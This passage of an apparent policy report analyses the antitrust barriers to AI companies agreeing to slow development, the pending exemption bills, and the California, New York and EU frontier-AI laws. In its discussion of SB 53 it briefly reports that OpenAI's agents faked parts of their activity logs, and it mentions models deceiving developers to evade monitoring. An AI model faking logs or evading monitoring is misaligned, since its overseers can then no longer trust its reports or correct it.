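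Companies that fix prices are in a prisoner's dilemma too. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Antitrust law is meant to keep them in this dilemma because customers benefit from it. A race between AI companies may also benefit customers by giving them better models sooner, but it can harm people who never bought anything. Courts have largely refused to weigh that kind of harm in antitrust cases.

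### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute since 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only to agreements, so OpenAI, acting alone, could pause its training in September without anyone's permission.

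Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. A plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

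Antitrust law usually treats an agreement to limit output like price fixing. If all the oil producers in a region agree to pump less, the price rises even if they never discuss it. AI companies that agreed to hold back better models could still sell as many subscriptions as before, so a court might hesitate to call this a limit on output. But their customers would pay the same for an older product, and each company would save the money it would have spent keeping up with the others. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers helped develop a proposed exemption, warns that even a joint decision to offer new models only to trusted partners at first could count as a *per se* violation.

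Company lawyers are cautious because of the penalties, and a lawyer might advise against an agreement even if the companies had a good chance of winning in court. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors would be unlikely to bring criminal charges over a public agreement about safety. The larger threat is a civil suit, in which customers can claim three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year because of a slowdown. The damages would be $480 million, or $1.44 billion after tripling, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

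### Why public safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price. Engineers could discuss fees with a client only after the client had chosen them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty design work that would endanger the public. The argument that AI companies are in a race to the bottom is similar.

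In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the society's defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a court applying the Sherman Act may not ask whether competition is good or bad for a particular industry. Anyone who believes competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress to make an exception. The Court took the same view in 2021, when it rejected the argument that limits on benefits for college athletes should be excused because college sport serves social purposes beyond competition.

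AI companies could therefore prove that racing is dangerous and still lose. The decision leaves them some arguments. The engineers' ban covered every job, however simple, and had no end date. The Court also accepted that some professional rules promote competition. Developers might argue that a short delay benefits the market by giving customers a product they can trust. They might also attach the delay to a lawful joint project. If three companies spend a month testing one another's models, a promise not to release them before the tests end could be a reasonable part of the testing. A promise that nobody will train a model above a certain level of capability for a year is much harder to defend as part of a joint project.

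Antitrust experts disagree about how much cooperation the law allows. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one contributor thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation on safety. Another objected that the engineers' case arguably prohibits weighing safety against lost competition, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it.

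### How companies have misused cooperation on safety

Judges also have historical reasons to distrust competitors who say they are cooperating for safety. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers that most states have written into law. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, began to win customers with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive who sat on the society's boiler committee helped write a letter asking the committee about such delays. The committee's chairman, who had also worked on the letter, drafted a reply implying that the delays were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had used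 its authority, even though the society had gained nothing.

In *Allied Tube* (1988), a private fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies claimed the legal protection that covers lobbying a legislature. The Court rejected this claim because the association's members were private parties with money at stake. It accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and the process prevents interested companies from biasing the result.

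The closest precedent for a joint slowdown is a 1969 case that never went to trial. That January, the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents and research on these controls, which appeared to serve the public. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others, and had coordinated what they told California about when the equipment would be ready. The defendants settled that October without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

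A pacing agreement would differ because AI companies would slow their work on capability while continuing their work on safety. But an agreement on minimum safeguards could repeat what the car makers allegedly did if it discouraged companies from exceeding the minimum. Developers can reduce that danger by stating that each remains free to adopt and advertise stricter safeguards.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

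Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the forms that cooperation between AI companies could take, from joint testing to agreed pauses. The precedents suggest roughly this order of legal risk:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low | Each company still decides what to build and sell |
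| Common tests | Low | Companies can still compete on the results |
| Shared minimum standards | Moderate | Leading companies can use them to keep out smaller ones |
| Agreed release delays | High | Customers wait longer for better products |
| Agreed limits on capability | Very high | Companies stop competing on what matters most to them |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so fear of antitrust suits does not prevent all cooperation, but it seems to prevent some that is probably legal. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. ProMarket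 has also warned that rivals who form a coalition and share sensitive information to protect critical software could violate section 1. The risk is real if people who meet to discuss attacks also learn one another's release dates, so companies should limit the meetings to technical staff and leave out prices and product plans.

Release delays are the first hard case. A 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Just Security gives the example of several companies that would each be willing to allow more time, but only if the others did too, because a company that waited alone would fall behind. If they jointly offered 90 days, the public might be safer, but the companies would also have agreed to keep their new models off the market for two more months.

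### Can companies get approval under existing law?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Participants that notify the antitrust agencies in time are liable only for actual damages, not triple. The Act could suit a formal venture to develop safety tests, but it does not protect an agreement that restricts the participants' other research, as a limit on capability would. The Act also protects standard-setting organisations, but not the companies that take part in them. Just Security points out that the notification procedure assumes a formal contract, which is of little use to a researcher who has just found a flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another company.

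Companies can instead describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. A favourable answer makes a government lawsuit unlikely, but the answer usually takes months, and customers can still sue.

General guidance would reach more companies. The agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), they began consulting on new ones in February 2026. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged the agencies to address AI safety and security specifically in the new guidelines. The agencies issued similar guidance on cybersecurity in April 2014, when they said that antitrust law should not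 prevent legitimate sharing of information about threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing 20 months later.

The Defense Production Act is the only existing federal law that might protect an agreement to slow down. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence is threatened, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. In 2020 the government used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress designed the Act mainly to increase supply in an emergency, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to slow development. The president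 must also be willing to sponsor the agreement, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

European law is somewhat more open to arguments about public benefit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. In 2021, however, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning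 diesel exhaust better than the law required. A shared safety minimum therefore has a reasonable chance of exemption. A limit on capability that every leading developer accepted would probably not qualify, because little competition on capability would remain.

### The lawsuit over the September endorsements

Six days after rival executives endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, that would reduce the value of a subscription. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself,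 or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The AI plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that the companies made an agreement. The executives endorsed a general aim without settling on any pace or date, and competitors can share an opinion without making a deal. Public statements can still support a claim, however. Airline passengers sued four US carriers in 2015, arguing that executives had used public remarks about "capacity discipline" to signal that they would all limit the number of seats. The judge allowed the case to proceed, and two airlines settled for a combined $60 million. The AI plaintiffs will also have to show that the companies' products became worse than they would have been without an agreement, which is difficult when new models appear every few weeks.

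Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman had seen no need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks now appear in the case. They may disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in AI companies, and much of that work, such as admitting evaluators, requires no agreement with a rival. Amodei was right to be cautious about coordination between companies. But a waiver from the administration alone would give them little protection, since the Justice Department can promise not to sue but cannot stop subscribers from suing.

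The administration has refused to grant an antitrust exemption. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to The Next Web's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He thought product liability and market pressure already gave them enough reason to be careful. He added that companies worried about superintelligence could agree not to create it. If the two companies literally did so, they would be making the kind of agreement the Sherman Act covers.

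Other officials suspect the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. A company could consistently ask for both if it wants a law but would accept an agreement in the meantime. Still, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the exemption as a way for the leading companies to protect their position.

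### The exemption bill

Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had proposed an exemption on July 23, before the argument about pacing became so public. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information or help one another in good faith to deal with certain AI security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI to reduce those risks.

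The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, theft by China and other hostile states, and AI that humans can no longer properly oversee or shut down. The bill also covers recursive self-improvement if it creates a substantial risk of one of these. The bill could therefore protect the kind of pacing Amodei proposed in September. Google's statement of support, in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), mentions only sharing information about threats and working on standards and benchmarks.

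Before delaying anything together, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction. If someone sued them, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult for a market leader, which gains commercially from almost any delay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, perhaps by giving Chinese developers time to catch up.

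These are substantial safeguards, but the bill has gaps. The companies would have to give notice but would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notices would be secret, so customers might not know that an agreement existed. The explicit ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts applies to the provision on sharing information but not to the one on delays. The requirement that safety be the only purpose should rule out price fixing under the delay provision too, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

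The bill would also let companies enforce an agreement to delay in court. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, but if the agreement were legal, the companies could include a payment for breaking it and sue a member that cheated. A large enough payment would work like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, although only for companies that chose to sign.

Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June Representative Bob Latta offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers nearly the same risks as the July bill, but its wording protects exchanges of information about coordinated delays, whereas the July bill expressly protects the agreements themselves. The amendment would also let the government withdraw the protection if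 it determined that companies were acting unreasonably. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the final version will contain one. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* still lists it there. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

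### Do AI companies need an exemption?

Just Security argues for the bill mainly on grounds of speed and certainty. Researchers need to share some discoveries within days, and agency guidance would not protect them from private lawsuits or claims under state law. An exemption would also let companies delay a dangerous model before legislators had worked out the right rule. The 2015 cybersecurity exemption may not have made much more conduct legal, but it made companies much more certain about what the law allowed.

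Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and argue that there are ways to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Almost all the Chamber's contributors also opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance. One cited the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance because AI developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Others expected Congress to write a crude exemption that new technology would soon make obsolete. Antitrust specialists are unusually sceptical of exemptions, but they also know best how companies have abused them.

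The opponents have the stronger case on threat information and common tests. Existing law probably allows both, and clear guidance with quick review letters would remove much of the fear that Meserole described. But guidance cannot make an agreed limit on capability legally safe, because the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court or prevent customers from suing. Companies that want to slow down together need Congress either to permit an agreement or to set the limit by law.

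### Why a government mandate is different

If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, a company that obeyed would not be making an agreement with its rivals, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply. Congress can legally restrict competition in ways that companies cannot. Developers could also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint requests to government since the 1960s, even when they come from competitors who hope to benefit.

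However, the government has to give an actual order. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval was no defence. So Trump's signature on the White House accord would not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings under it to agree on a pace. A law that required developers to choose a limit among themselves would not protect them either, unless it also exempted them from antitrust law, because the limit would still be a private agreement.

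A mandate also binds companies that would rather not take part. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, Meta or xAI could refuse to join a delay and overtake the companies that did. Under a mandate, a regulator could fine them, and officials who answer to voters would decide how long it lasted. But Congress would have to agree on a limit and keep it up to date, whereas an exemption would leave that work to the companies.

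## Which laws already bind all developers, and how do industry standards feed into them?

Congress has passed no law on how companies develop frontier AI, so the binding rules come from American states and from Europe. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws can apply to developers based elsewhere. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and none of the five leading developers is likely to give up New York's customers to avoid it.

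| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| **Computing power used in training** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| **Yearly revenue at which the main duties begin** | $500 million | $500 million | None |
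| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice) |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

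### Disclosure in the American states

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This last duty is unusual because it covers unreleased models.

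None of this requires the developer to be careful. A California State Assembly analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a company manages catastrophic risks. The company must then follow its own framework, but it may weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent this. Because SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking promises, not for taking risks, a company with a vague framework is also safer from prosecution than one with a strict framework.

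The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. One category in the Act requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could arguably have applied it, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The Attorney General, Rob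 Bonta, is investigating the break-in, but the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

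There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to give legislators the evidence to base stricter rules on. But it can do that only if companies have to report the incidents that matter, and in November Ziosi and colleagues still listed better incident reporting among California's unfinished tasks.

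New York came close to requiring more. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, only the statement of intent still says that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

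New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave its financial regulator the power to write further rules. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a large developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in May 2026, would set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves.

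Illinois's law of July 6 is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like the audits under the White House accord, they test a company against its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a weak framework can pass.

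### A duty to reduce risk in Europe

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

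The duty to mitigate risks is the main difference from American law. A company that described its risks honestly and did nothing about them could satisfy SB 53 but would violate the AI Act. The Commission can also demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It gained these powers on August 2, 2026, although models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not enforcement against general-purpose models.

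Even so, the Act does little to slow the race. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. A company that needs more time to satisfy the Commission can also release its model in the United States first.

### How a standard becomes binding

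A legislature cannot specify how to test an AI model for an ability nobody has seen yet. Laws about technical subjects therefore usually state a general duty and leave the details to standards, which engineers can revise more quickly than a legislature can amend a law.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to name it in a statute, as most American states did with the boiler code. A law that names one edition soon goes out of date, but adopting every future edition lets a private committee change the law without a vote. SB 53 takes a much weaker approach, requiring a developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The company has to address them but does not have to follow them. The Act goes further on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance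 document, even a voluntary one, that is at least as strict as California's own rules. A company that chooses to follow that document instead violates California law if it fails to meet the document's standards.

European product law relies on a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method meets the law's requirements. Most companies follow the standard because doing so is cheaper than arguing with a regulator.

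A duty to explain departures from a standard puts less pressure on companies. Firms listed on the London Stock Exchange must either follow a code on how to run their boards or tell investors why they don't. This works if someone reads the explanation and can punish a bad one. Investors can sell their shares, but people who might suffer from an AI disaster have no similar response.

Governments can also set standards as customers. A cloud computing company that wants to store US government data generally needs approval under FedRAMP, a program that tests it against federal security standards. Many companies accept the cost because the contracts are valuable. The government could also make safety audits a condition of its contracts without passing a law, but a developer that does not want the contracts could ignore the requirement, and a new administration could drop it.

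Courts can consider an industry standard even when no statute mentions it. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers as a result. Judges consider industry practice when deciding what is reasonable, but they do not have to accept it as enough. In 1928, the crews of two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held in 1932 that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. AI developers therefore could not safely defend themselves by showing that their rivals skipped the same precautions. Complying with SB 53 does not protect them either, because the Act's duties are in addition to those under other laws. However, courts act after the harm, and damages cannot make up for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible.

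### One case: the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act combines several of these routes. Until a European standard for general-purpose models exists, companies can sign a code of practice and rely on it to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must use other adequate means to show that it complies. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, about a thousand participants commented, and the Commission published the code in July 2025.

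The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and turns the Act's short list of duties into a procedure. A signatory must assess four dangers in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It sets in advance the levels of risk it will accept, and it may proceed only if the model stays within them. Before release, it sends the Commission a report explaining why it decided to proceed. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

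The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description much better than California's, but it is less clear that the Code applies to a model still being tested in the United States.

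By August 2025, when the Commission listed the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta did not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. So four of the five leading developers had accepted the same safety procedure, including xAI, which was slow to publish its own framework.

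Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it is still bound by the Act and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Refusing a voluntary agreement like the Paris Call would have left it with no obligations under that agreement. Staying outside the Code saves a company some paperwork but increases its legal risk, because the Commission can check a signatory against a known text and, under the Act, must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

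The Code's main limitation is that each company still chooses how much risk to accept. Two signatories could assess the same danger with equal rigor and accept different levels of risk. The Commission can challenge a level it finds too high, which no American state can do. The minimum level of care in Europe will therefore depend on how often the Commission does this and whether the courts support it.

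### Regulatory markets

Officials who judge whether a developer is careful enough need to understand the models about as well as the developer does, and governments struggle to hire people with that knowledge. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark propose leaving much of the work to licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would design the rules, tests and monitoring, and every developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to achieve the outcome at the lowest cost and with the least interference. The government would supervise them and revoke the license of any that failed.

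The regulators might compete on leniency instead. A developer that chooses and pays its regulator has a reason to choose an easy one, just as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop among rating agencies for the best grade on their mortgage bonds. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $10 million a year in fees, but the regulator would lose $100 million if the government caught it and revoked its license. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least 10% a year.

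Frontier AI makes this harder to prevent. There are only five leading developers, so a private regulator might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. Outcomes are also hard to measure. A government can count car accidents and compare the regulators' records, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that a regulator is doing its job. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

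Bova, Di Stefano and Han modeled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can backfire, because developers adapt to how closely the regulators look, and the regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. They recommend that the government pay regulators by default and withhold payment from those that miss something they should have caught.

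No government has yet set up a full regulatory market for frontier AI. A federal draft bill of June 2026 borrowed the idea of licensing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed organizations to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, a stricter test than Illinois's. These organizations would have checked compliance with federal law but not written the rules.

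### Who gets to make the rules?

The same draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has divided Washington since 2025. Federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the 15-day deadline were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

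A federal ceiling on state laws can be stricter than the laws it replaces. The draft required an audit every six months, compared with once a year in Illinois, and allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. But it would have stopped states from responding to a new danger while Congress was deadlocked. The worst case for safety is a ban on state rules with no federal rule in their place, which is roughly what Congress considered in 2025.

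That proposal would have suspended most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up after widespread opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the executive order Trump signed on December 11, 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute.

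Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the three-year draft in June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised against passing it as written and called for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions.

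Companies' argument that they cannot follow 50 different laws is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety, where the three state laws are so similar that DWT considers them a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026), of Capitol News Illinois, reports that lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at about 40%. State laws also do not give one leading developer an unfair advantage over another, because a strict rule in New York, for example, binds every company that sells there and so can work like a common rule. The strongest argument for federal law is that states have less expertise, less access to classified information about threats, and less power to stop a dangerous project.

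California's SB 53 overrides any rule on catastrophic AI risk that a city or county adopted after the start of 2025, but it gives way to federal law. The state's legislators evidently saw some value in having one state rule instead of many local ones.

After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, but considers a federal standard possible now. Bills not passed by early January lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto what the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that this situation creates an opportunity for light regulation that both sides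 could accept.

A compromise would probably include a ceiling on state AI rules, because Trump has wanted one from Congress since 2025 and Democrats could demand mandatory audits in return. The ceiling would stop states from adding stricter rules later, so Democrats would have good reason to insist on an expiry date, as in the June draft, and on auditors who judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

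## What could a law on release and speed require?

Current American laws make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. They do not let an official stop a model before its release, nor do they limit how fast a company builds the next one. Since June 2026, executives, researchers and politicians have proposed rules that would do one or both. The more a rule reduces what a company gains by hurrying, the more it would slow the race.

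### Approval before release

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed aircraft-style approval for models above a certain threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would have to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

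Amodei would limit the government's power to block or reverse a release to the four dangers. He would also add protections against political favoritism, since an official could block a product worth billions to punish a company whose leaders have displeased the president. Reversal would work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

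A fixed review period does little to slow the race, because it delays every company equally and the first to finish training is still the first to sell. A review makes hurrying less attractive only if it includes a test that rushed models fail more often than careful ones. In the first payoff table above, a company that hurries against a careful rival gets 5 instead of 3. Suppose that failing the test leaves it with 1, as if it had fallen behind. The company then does worse on average by hurrying if more than half of rushed models fail.

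The United States has only a voluntary version, a review of up to 30 days that Trump's executive order of June 2 told officials to design. The order created no mandatory licensing (EM360Tech, 2026).

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026). The duties would depend on what a model can do, so they would still apply to a company that reached a dangerous ability with little computing power. Five days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported third-party safety reviews. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), the measure was the FRONTIER Act's requirement that leading developers let independent verification organizations into their companies.

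On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. But Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that their essay includes no government role and no means of enforcement. Without those, companies would only be making another voluntary pledge.

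### Five principles for legislation

Amodei published his own plan for legislation a few hours before that essay. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the company must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Independent evaluators or regulators see the sensitive details |
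| Testing and auditing | Submit models to mandatory tests | Government agencies or third parties they license |
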